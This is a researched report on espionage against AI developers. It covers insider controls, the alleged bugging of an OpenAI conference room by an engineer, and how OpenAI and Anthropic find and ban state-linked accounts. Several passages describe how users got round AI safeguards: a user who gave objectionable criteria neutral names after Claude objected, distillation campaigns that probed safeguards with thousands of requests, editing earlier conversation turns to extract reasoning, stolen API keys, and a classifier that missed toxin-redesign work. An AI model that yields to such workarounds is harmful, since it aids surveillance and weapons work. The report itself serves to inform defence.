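Developers also try to limit the damage that any employee could do. RAND's 2024 study of model weight security recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of controlled systems, cutting the number of people with access and running a programme to detect insider threats. A company at level three of RAND's security scale can probably stop both malicious insiders and ordinary criminals.

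Anthropic adopted some of these measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It required a second person to approve access to the weights and began to limit how quickly data could leave its systems. Anthropic did not claim that the security standard it adopted would stop insiders recruited by a state. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

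OpenAI has separated its projects from one another. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that staff working on the o1 model could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues on the same project. The company kept some technology on computers with no internet connection and used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms. Such rules limit what any one spy can learn, but they also make it harder for researchers to help each other.

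An insider at an AI developer can misuse its models as well as steal them. Companies use their newest models internally, sometimes in versions without safeguards, for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that an employee working with a foreign government could use such a model for attacks, steal its weights or sabotage the training of its successor.

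Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access, how they log and monitor what employees do, and how often employees break security rules. They recommend doing this in confidence, because a public account could help spies. That is sensible, but it would prevent outsiders from comparing companies' defences.

The law now requires some planning but few specific defences. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to follow what they publish, but neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and commits its signatories to protect against insiders.

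According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic were still only around level three in December 2026, and a foreign intelligence service can give an insider much more help than an ordinary thief would have. Gekker and colleagues' *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting people with access to sensitive AI as a task for companies and governments together, but the experts they consulted didn't rank it among the ten most important.

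### Strangers, money and romance

OpenAI also trains its staff to recognise approaches from outsiders. In one training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and gradually asks about work. Mint reports that company leaders have also warned of people who offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce employees. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

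OpenAI illustrates the danger of seduction with a story about an American diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne. When he turned her away, they sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man.

Under the everyday rules, employees shouldn't wear the company's logo outside the office, should use screen filters on public transport, and should wipe whiteboards clean in case a spy has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff.

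These warnings cost little, and they address a kind of leak that computer security can't prevent, since an employee can describe a research result from memory. Nobody has published evidence of how well they work. They prepare loyal staff for approaches by strangers, but do less about an employee who has already decided to help someone else. OpenAI had given the training before federal agents arrested one of its employees for allegedly planting a listening device.

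### Are Chinese spies already inside?

In the autumn of 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic that September, said that China already had spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When the podcast host Patrick Bet-David asked how sure he was, Coxon said 90 per cent. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of model development. He raised the subject to argue that an American lead gives little protection, because China could steal the latest advances whenever it wanted.

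Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which drew on a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

Coxon offered an inference, and neither outlet quotes him as naming a person or an incident. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports his view that AI companies hire quickly from around the world with minimal vetting, while defence contractors face strict background checks and limits on employing foreigners. He would know how thoroughly the two companies had vetted him, but as a pretraining researcher he wouldn't normally know what their security teams had found.

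Triolo's reply, as reported, contains no evidence either. He objected to the claim being made but didn't try to disprove it, which would be almost impossible.

How likely the claim is depends on what counts as a spy. China has the motive and the means, and the two companies have added thousands of employees quickly, so it would be surprising if nobody at either company had ever passed something useful to a contact who reports to Chinese intelligence. The claim that there is a trained officer working under cover, or an agent with access to the weights, is much stronger, and Coxon's argument doesn't justify a probability near 90 per cent for it. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but this is a rule of thumb, and his business is finding spies.

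Court cases don't settle the question. No public case involves a Chinese agent at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the judge in Ding's case found too little evidence that he had meant to help the Chinese government.

### What stricter hiring rules would cost

Coxon wants mandatory background checks, tighter government-style security and possibly hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. Some Trump administration officials see Chinese employees at AI companies as a weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing.

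There is a reasonable argument for paying attention to nationality. A foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, so even a loyal employee may face pressure that an American colleague would not. The eleven governments' warning about North Korea also shows that some states make great efforts to place workers abroad.

But American AI research relies heavily on people from China. In 2022 they made up 38 per cent of top AI researchers working in the United States, and Americans made up 37 per cent, according to the think tank MacroPolo. In 2019 the shares were 27 and 31 per cent. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at a leading conference and classified them by where they took their first degree, so its figures include university researchers and people who have since become American citizens. Antena 3 wrongly presents the 38 per cent as the share of employees at American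 AI labs, which none of the labs publishes.

A broad ban would still remove many of the people who build American models, and some of them would probably go to work for Chinese competitors, taking with them expertise that the ban was meant to keep from Chinese spies. Employers' efforts against North Korean impostors must also comply with American laws on discrimination, immigration and privacy, as lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*.

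Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen who had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rule against foreign staff would not have excluded him, but limits on which employees could open users' accounts might have stopped him. Developers would lose far less talent by checking everyone with access to the weights than by banning foreign staff, and the checks would also cover people like Abouammo.

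### China's limits on its own researchers

In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might disclose confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return whom they had met.

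Some travel restrictions came through employers. In March 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, so they could no longer travel abroad freely.

Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Such travel limits would protect Chinese companies' secrets from foreign intelligence services and make it harder for American companies to hire away their staff.

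## The recording device in an OpenAI conference room

FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer employed by OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives held meetings. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Senior American officials presented the arrest as a defence of American technology against foreign threats, but prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage.

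Alfozan studied computer science at MIT and worked at Meta for five years. In 2023 he became a venture partner at Raed Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan*. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 for $385,000 a year and a $2.2 million equity grant. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and had applied for citizenship.

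### From the recorder to a suspect

On 30 September OpenAI staff found a small recorder behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and business deals, and sometimes to meet government officials. Only executives and their assistants could book it, and Alfozan was not authorized to be there.

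The company called the recorder sophisticated because it used encryption and was designed to avoid detection. The hardware was much plainer, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, made by a company in Shenzhen. An engineer could have built the recorder at home with some help from a chatbot, and the FBI believes that Alfozan built it that way.

Four kinds of evidence led investigators to him:

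- **Cameras.** The room had no camera when the recorder went in, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it on ten days in September. On 28 September, the day someone compiled the recorder's software, he was nearby for more than four hours.
- **Internal searches.** About six weeks earlier, he had allegedly asked a productivity agent for OpenAI staff which meeting rooms held six or more people, and where executives and outside partners usually met.
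- **Chatbot questions.** Between 24 and 30 September, someone used an account linked to his wife to ask a chatbot about building, hiding and remotely operating a recorder. The account shared identifiers and network addresses with Alfozan's own. Prosecutors haven't charged his wife.
- **OpenAI's models.** The company says it used them "to understand the device and where it had come from", and so identified the employee who had planted it.

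Most of these details come from an FBI agent's sworn statement, which *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes at length. The agent relied on camera footage and logs, so the case against Alfozan doesn't seem to depend on what OpenAI's models concluded. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser, said that people probably did the key investigative work and that OpenAI had a marketing reason to credit its AI, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*. He also worried that the company might have destroyed fingerprints or DNA by handling the recorder itself. OpenAI's claim is fairly modest, though, since current models are good at working out what an unfamiliar circuit board does.

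The FBI hasn't said publicly which company's chatbot answered the questions. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had the questions in its logs.

After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed a man, whom the FBI identifies as Alfozan, coming in and looking behind the television. That day he also left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board of the same make, and removed the board. He collected the bag from lost property the next day and then reported in writing that someone had stolen a credit card, about $500 and several other things from it, but he didn't list the recording board.

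OpenAI's defences worked less well before 30 September. An engineer who had no reason to be in the executives' room allegedly got into it unnoticed. He had used a company tool to ask where they met, and it kept a record of his questions. Gioino asked OpenAI whether those questions had raised an alarm at the time, but it hadn't replied when she published. A question about the size of meeting rooms is ordinary, so it would have been hard to pick out in advance. Google had a similar problem with Linwei Ding, because its logs were useful mainly once someone had a reason to read them.

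### What the recordings contain

In October it wasn't clear whether the recorder had recorded anything. OpenAI copied its memory card but couldn't recover or decrypt any files. Prosecutors could still bring the charge because the law also covers attempts to intercept a conversation.

On 23 November, prosecutors told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that the files included dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Prosecutors said Alfozan kept AI-generated transcripts, sorted the files by date, renamed them according to their content and uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone also held pictures of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

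At least one recording was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* ("A Saudi engineer at OpenAI secretly recorded the company's meetings"), which is based on a *Financial Times* report. Antena 3 doesn't name the government. It reports more than 160 hours of audio in total.

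The recorder that staff found on 30 September can't have made all the recordings prosecutors describe during a single placement behind the television. If it was placed there on 28 September, it was there for less than 72 hours. So if prosecutors are right, either the same recorder had been in place before or there were others. Prosecutors say Alfozan's phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. His visits to the area on ten different days would also fit this.

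If someone had been recording executives since early September, OpenAI's checks missed it for weeks, and its security appears to have worked less well than finding a bug within two days suggested. On 13 October, before prosecutors disclosed the recordings, OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement may still be true, since a meeting-room recorder collects none of those things.

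### The evidence for a Saudi link

Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they haven't named. The most recent were on 5 October, the day of the camera footage and the bag. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and urged him to join it, writing in one message, "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" Alfozan agreed, but said he wouldn't leave until his OpenAI shares had vested.

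The messages show that someone close to the Saudi state wanted to hire him, but not that anyone asked him to record his employer. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) notes, citing CNBC, that prosecutors didn't say whether the royal had directed him to plant a recorder or take anything. The job offer is slight evidence against such direction, because an intelligence service with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there. But a new employee who brought a record of OpenAI's plans would also be useful to a Saudi AI company, whoever had the idea of collecting it.

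His interest in OpenAI's dealings with Saudi Arabia is more suggestive. According to Antena 3, prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. He looked up a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI's offices on 9 September, and later searched for internal messages about it. In August and September he was in contact with people from the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha.

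A government negotiating with OpenAI would have liked to know what the company's executives said in private, but Alfozan had his own reasons to follow these meetings. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and was often present where Silicon Valley and the kingdom did business. The minister had attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco that month. Alfozan had also written to Prince Khalid bin Bader al-Saud, a fellow partner at Raed Ventures, about joining the prince's AI start-up, Echelon, after OpenAI's planned stock market listing. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) notes that the prince is not accused of anything.

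In October, prosecutors wrote that the engineer might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The distinction between those motives also mattered a great deal in the judge's decision on Ding's espionage charges.

### The flights and the consulate's offer

The travel arrangements look worse in summary than in detail. Alfozan, his wife and their three-month-old son had one-way tickets to Riyadh via Istanbul for 12 October. After his arrest on 9 October, the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles booked his wife and son on a flight a day earlier than planned. They instead left on 10 October with tickets bought by a Saudi naval officer.

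Prosecutors said the man who paid for the mother and baby to fly home was a Saudi military official. He is also the wife's brother-in-law, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, and a relative could pay for those flights after such an arrest without instructions from a government. The consulate's booking is better evidence of official interest, though consulates also help citizens' families in trouble.

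Alfozan's lawyers also explained the original tickets. They said his wife's work authorisation had ended and she couldn't stay in the country beyond 12 October, while he was about to start parental leave. He had made the trip between the two countries 20 times in five years. The one-way tickets are harder to explain, particularly since prosecutors say his notes suggested he meant to retrieve the recorders before leaving the company. But if he planned to stay at OpenAI until his shares vested, he would have had reason to come back.

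The consulate also offered to pay Alfozan's entire bond, whatever the amount. At the bail hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether that would hold "even if I set it at $10 million", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, and compared the offer to a blank check. Bail discourages defendants from fleeing because they would lose money, but Alfozan would have lost nothing if the consulate paid. His lawyers said he was willing to put up his entire wealth, about $1 million, but Tse doubted he would be risking anything if the consulate could repay him. Tse kept him in jail as a flight risk.

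The offer is some indication of how much the Saudi authorities wanted him out of jail, but not of why. They might have been protecting a source, or a well-connected citizen whom the Saudi press had praised as a technology pioneer. The consulate didn't respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

### The defence and the decision on bail

Alfozan's lawyers deny that he stole trade secrets for Saudi Arabia and say he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government". They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They told the court that some of the electronics agents found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

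A tinkerer might well own several circuit boards and use a chatbot to help program them. Tinkering is a much weaker explanation for the audio files. If prosecutors have described them correctly, he recorded dozens of meetings he had no right to attend, then transcribed and catalogued them. That suggests he wanted the contents, but it doesn't show whom they were for.

In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. His lawyers quickly asked for his release. Prosecutors responded with the filing about the audio files, saying many of them involved "what may be trade secrets". At the hearing on 24 November, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had certainly found trade-secret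 material on the computer.

The prosecutors' position on trade secrets hardened within about a week, but having the material isn't the same as the crime of stealing it, which also depends on what he intended. They have not withdrawn the admission on espionage and acting as a foreign agent in anything they have disclosed since. They did write that he had been in frequent touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording.

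Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." Alfozan had to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, which addressed the concern about the consulate. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that he may not contact OpenAI staff or see company information beyond what the court allows for his defence. Tse decided only whether to hold him before trial on the existing charge, not whether he was guilty.

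Officials had described the case very differently at the time of the arrest. FBI Director Kash Patel linked it to one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used it to praise the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Attorney General Todd Blanche called it an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications". These statements came out before investigators had disclosed any recordings, and they encouraged readers to assume a foreign government was involved. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted that the complaint didn't allege that Saudi Arabia had directed or taken part in anything.

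The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge who threw out Ding's espionage convictions. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria set the date on 17 November after the defence asked for a speedy trial, and said he was worried that the defence wasn't getting all the evidence it should. A week later, with hundreds of recordings to go through, the defence was planning to ask for a delay. Prosecutors object to the defence's plan to have Anthropic's Claude review the evidence.

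### What prosecutors proved in the Twitter case

Saudi Arabia has recruited employees of a San Francisco technology company before. In a criminal complaint, FBI agent Letitia Wu (2019) accused three men of acting as agents of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, at various times between November 2014 and October 2018. One was Abouammo, the Twitter employee a jury convicted in 2022. The others were Ali Alzabarah, who had also worked at Twitter, and Ahmed Almutairi, their go-between with Saudi officials.

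Someone can be convicted of acting as an unregistered foreign agent without taking a trade secret, but prosecutors must prove that the person agreed to work under a foreign government's direction or control. They proved this against Abouammo with evidence that he traded details of critics' accounts for money and a luxury watch.

Prosecutors haven't alleged such an exchange in Alfozan's case. They say that a royal offered him a job, that he knew a minister and that a consulate tried to help him after his arrest. They haven't said that any of them asked for the recordings, paid for them or received one. Even "state-aligned" would be too strong a label for what he allegedly did, because nobody has shown that the recordings served a Saudi aim.

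The type of information also differs. Twitter's records of who ran an anonymous account were valuable to a government that wanted to find its critics but of little use to the employee who looked them up, whereas an engineer with a job offer from a Saudi start-up could have used OpenAI's plans himself. The recordings are therefore weaker evidence of a foreign customer than Abouammo's searches were.

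The Twitter case also explains why prosecutors fought so hard over bail. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him about his searches, and only Abouammo stood trial. The case took a long time to build, and the FBI filed its complaint almost five years after the first conduct it covered. Prosecutors had held Alfozan's computer for only a few weeks when they admitted they knew of no espionage, and they have told the court that more serious charges may follow.

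## How AI companies find and ban state-linked accounts

To find a foreign intelligence service among its customers, an AI company has to search millions of accounts, nearly all of which belong to people doing ordinary work.

OpenAI and Anthropic find and ban state-linked accounts in similar ways. An automated filter, unusual account data or a tip draws attention to an account. Investigators look for connected accounts, read what the users did and try to identify them. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to build new filters.

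### What starts an investigation

The companies seldom tell the full story of how they found someone, but they have disclosed enough for a comparison.

| Case | What started the investigation | What helped identify the users |
|---|---|---|
| Five hacking groups (OpenAI, 2024) | A tip from Microsoft | Servers and online identities that Microsoft already watched |
| SweetSpecter (OpenAI, 2024) | A tip from an unnamed source | The same infrastructure as the phishing emails |
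| GTG-1002 (Anthropic, 2025) | An automated detection system | Relay network, targets and office hours |
| Chinese-language phishing accounts (OpenAI, 2025) | Unknown | An email address that had also sent phishing messages |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic, 2026) | A tip from people who investigate the mercenary group Wagner | Public reporting on the people involved |
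| Chinese police and state security, GTG-14021 (Anthropic, 2026) | Unknown | Government templates and, in two of the three operations, a shared VPN server |
| Copying by Chinese AI companies (Anthropic, 2026) | Irregular account data | Matching network addresses and metadata |

OpenAI relied on tips for both of its main espionage cases in 2024. AI companies now find more cases themselves. Anthropic credits outside tips for only two of the nine influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) in its September 2026 report. It attributes the other seven to its own detection systems and investigations, but rarely explains what prompted an investigation.

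One of the two tips led Anthropic to a user with suspected links to Russian intelligence. INPACT, whose All Eyes on Wagner project tracks the mercenary group, helped find the user, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user had Claude produce daily content for a radio station Wagner set up, and kept records on opposition politicians. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, an influence organisation that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, is thought to have taken over in late 2023. Most of the content looked like a local journalist's work, so a filter might well have let it through.

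Much of what spies ask for, such as translating a text, changing some code or building a website, could also be an innocent request. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone", and its investigators therefore look at patterns of behaviour over time instead of judging single requests.

### From one account to a group

Operators often spread their work over many accounts, so a company that finds one still has to look for others. For example, an Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts under 16 organisations, each with a single user.

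The best evidence linking two accounts is a detail they are unlikely to share by chance, such as an email address that reportedly sent phishing messages and also registered a ChatGPT account. A shared VPN server is weaker evidence because a commercial VPN carries the traffic of many unrelated customers. Payment details can also help, for instance when thousands of new accounts pay with virtual cards.

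Patterns of use are vaguer evidence of who runs an account. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts, many of which were active in the same short periods, with each apparently doing one job. Their work overlapped with a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had described, and their hours of activity fitted the time zones of Korea and China. OpenAI found this consistent with North Korean hackers but wrote that it couldn't independently attribute the accounts to them.

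A company can ban a user without establishing who they work for, so a ban doesn't show that the company could prove a state's involvement. Anthropic couldn't tie a user in China who was designing an anti-torpedo system to any particular organisation, but it banned the account for weapons work and for using Claude from a country where it isn't on sale. The location rule is far easier to enforce than a rule against spying, because the company only has to show where the user is.

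Following links between accounts can also bring in some that did nothing harmful. Anthropic connected nine accounts with a small Russian team building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work.

After banning a group, Anthropic uses the group's habits to build automated detections for similar operations. Users adapt to such measures. When Claude objected that the user in Bangui was scoring radio staff on their politics, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

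### Why a filter can't do the job alone

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people working for a state. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the state-linked accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

| | State-linked | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
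| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |

The filter classifies about 99.9 per cent of accounts correctly, yet fewer than one in a hundred of the accounts it flags belongs to a spy. Innocent users outnumber spies by about 100,000 to one, so even a 0.1 per cent error rate produces over a hundred false alarms for each spy it catches. A company that banned every flagged account would ban about 10,000 innocent customers.

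People therefore have to check the flagged accounts. At half an hour each, checking all 10,090 would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. A team could do that once, but not if the filter flagged as many new accounts every week.

The company could make the filter stricter. Suppose it then catches only 50 of the 100 state-linked accounts but wrongly flags just 100 others. One flag in three is correct, and investigators can examine each one properly. The filter misses half of the accounts but may still catch at least one from nearly every group. If the 100 accounts belong to ten groups of ten and each miss is independent, the chance of missing every account in a particular group is about one in a thousand. Investigators who confirm one account can then trace the rest of its group.

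The misses won't be independent, because people in the same group send similar requests, and a filter that misses one will tend to miss the others. Lone users are even harder to catch. The consultant who designed Mali's surveillance platform had a single Claude subscription, so a filter that catches half of such accounts would have had a 50% chance of missing the whole operation.

A tip reduces the share of innocent accounts among those flagged much more than a better filter does. If Microsoft reports a set of servers that hackers use, for example, a company might find that 200 accounts connected through them, half of them state-linked. The original filter would flag 90 of the 100 state-linked accounts and, on average, 0.1 of the 100 innocent ones. The same filter's flags are more reliable here because state-linked accounts are much more common in this group than among all users.

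Two researchers with state support used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier, which was designed to keep known weapons from novices, let most of this through. The company concluded that it cannot reliably judge an expert's intentions in such a field with filters alone, and that it also needs information about the account and the institution behind it.

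### Regional blocks and identity checks

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI blocks China and North Korea. The blocks stop few determined users. Both groups of Chinese users in OpenAI's June 2026 report used VPNs, and the Russian drone team connected through rented servers.

The blocks still have some use because users in those countries have to disguise their location, which gives the company something to look for and a simple reason to ban them. But the disguise is poor evidence of spying, since many Chinese engineers use the same proxies for ordinary software work.

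Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of trouble, such as resold access or a connection from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Identity checks are useful when many alarms are false, because an innocent user loses a few minutes instead of an account. But criminals have already beaten similar checks elsewhere, including GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies. It created verified accounts in bulk at online exchanges and marketplaces. It also sent people to imitation websites where they completed a real identity check, and then took over the verified session. An intelligence service could do the same, or pay someone with a genuine passport to pass the check.

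Most of Anthropic's measures against distillation don't depend on knowing who the customer is. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training another model. Since its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of getting Claude to reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic uses separate classifiers to look for extraction attempts, and when it is confident it has found one, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts.

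These defences have to withstand repeated attempts. One lab sent Anthropic more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the lab built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked.

### Stolen API keys

An intruder with a real customer's API key bypasses many of these defences, because the account has a history and a paying owner in a permitted country. Anthropic describes the new restriction on altering conversations as covering new API accounts, so a long-standing customer's key might not be subject to it either.

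Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner, because the activity appears to be the owner's. Most stolen keys come from customers who left them in published code, mobile apps or websites, where thieves search for them on a large scale. One affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for keys and passwords. Another group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and that the thieves never broke into its own.

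A stolen key can last for weeks. ShinyHunters affiliates used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

When a thief uses a stolen key, banning the account would punish the victim. The company can cancel the key instead, but this interrupts the owner's own software, and the thief may have other keys. In one scheme, malicious software stayed on the victim's computer and sent the thief each new login after the old one stopped working.

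In its September report, Anthropic doesn't describe any state hacking or surveillance operation as running on stolen keys. Spies may rarely use them, or Anthropic may rarely recognise the spies who do. The proxy networks that Chinese labs used rely partly on stolen keys, so a state body that bought access from such a network could be using a stolen key without knowing it.

### What bans leave in place

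Banned users come back, as Alibaba did through its second pool of accounts. Anthropic expected the person behind the fake news in Bangladesh, who had rotated through 29 accounts, to open more.

Some state-linked users already have another model they can use if a company bans them. A user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. The user had also connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Banning the user from Claude wouldn't cut off access to that model.

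Software finished before a ban also keeps working afterward, as with Mali's surveillance platform. Engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a set of simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many banned users continue their activity elsewhere. The closest evidence is Anthropic's account of Zhipu, the Chinese lab that gave up on copying hacking skills from Fable. Its staff switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The account is good evidence of why they switched, which outsiders normally cannot see. But it covers only one lab, which was reacting to safeguards rather than a ban,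 and one of the substitutes was an older Anthropic model.

A few cases suggest that users move between companies. After OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to ChatGPT, Anthropic investigated and found a political campaign in Kenya using Claude. OpenAI also found a returning Russian influence operation using ChatGPT to write instructions that seemed meant for other companies' video generators.

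A full measurement would require companies to compare their banned users, and would still miss anyone who had switched to a downloaded model. A company could produce a cruder figure alone, such as the share of banned groups that it catches again within six months. That would undercount returning groups because some go unnoticed, but it would be better than a handful of anecdotes.

### How far to trust the threat reports

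Dan Tentler, the security company founder who doubted Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, wanted to see logs to verify it, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic could hardly publish them in full, because they would contain victims' data and working attack methods. An outside investigator could examine them in confidence, but Anthropic hasn't reported that anyone did.

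Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found as much scepticism as alarm. One security consultant, quoted by The Stack, rated Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value". Murray contrasted the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners, which gave detailed indicators of compromise. The comparison is fair, because governments also have secrets to protect. Anthropic replied that it had shared its indicators privately.

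The companies also decide which cases to make public. Anthropic's September report, for example, describes no operation by an American or European intelligence service. This may reflect who gets banned, since those services can buy access legitimately, while anyone in China, Russia or Iran breaks Anthropic's rules just by logging in. Readers can't tell whether there were other operations to find.

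Some reports touch directly on a company's business. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed Chinese users who had posted comments blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills. OpenAI needs those data centres, and its report described them as a foundation of American technological leadership. The posts attracted almost no attention, but OpenAI said they were worth reporting because they showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing. It also acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices and that the debate was legitimate. Even so, such a report could make it easier to dismiss Americans who object to a data centre near their homes.

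However, the companies also publish embarrassing findings about themselves, which suggests that their reports are not purely advertising. Anthropic admitted that Claude had helped produce guidance on controlling ten Chinese citizens, and that its safeguards had let through much of the Iranian surveillance software.

Influence campaigns are the easiest operations to confirm independently, because their results are public. Anthropic found a post on the X account of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matched Claude's text exactly. Anyone can view the post, but only Anthropic has the Claude output it matched. X appears to have suspended some of the accounts in OpenAI's June report without prompting from OpenAI.

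For hacking, the best confirmation comes from security firms that see the attacks directly. In 2025 OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with the China-linked hackers whom Volexity had judged to be using language models. The users' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks, and their programming work resembled malware that both Volexity and Proofpoint had described. OpenAI knew of the firms' findings, but its own evidence was different from theirs. An advisory from three US agencies, which CyberScoop noted came out in the same week as Anthropic's report, supports the distillation claims, although the agencies may have drawn on the companies' evidence.

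Surveillance is confirmed least often, because a security office that keeps files on clergy publishes nothing and its victims may never learn that the files exist. The Forbidden Stories investigation of S2T is a rare exception.

The companies can see what users typed, but they know less about who the users were or what happened next. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation after it goes live. For instance, it couldn't verify the millions of views shown on the dashboards of a Turkish firm that built an election-manipulation system for Malaysia. The accounts of what users asked Claude to do therefore deserve more trust than claims about states transforming their spy services, which require knowledge from outside the logs.

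### The cost to privacy

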